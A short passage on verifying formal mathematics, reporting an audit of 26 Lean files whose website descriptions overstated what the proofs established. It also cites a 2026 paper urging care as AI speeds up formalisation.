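One small audit suggests that wrong descriptions of proofs may be more common than kernel failures. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* tested the 26 Lean files behind its own website. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the site claimed more than the files proved.

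AI now produces formal mathematics faster than people can read it carefully. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics but warn that rushing it would probably do lasting damage.
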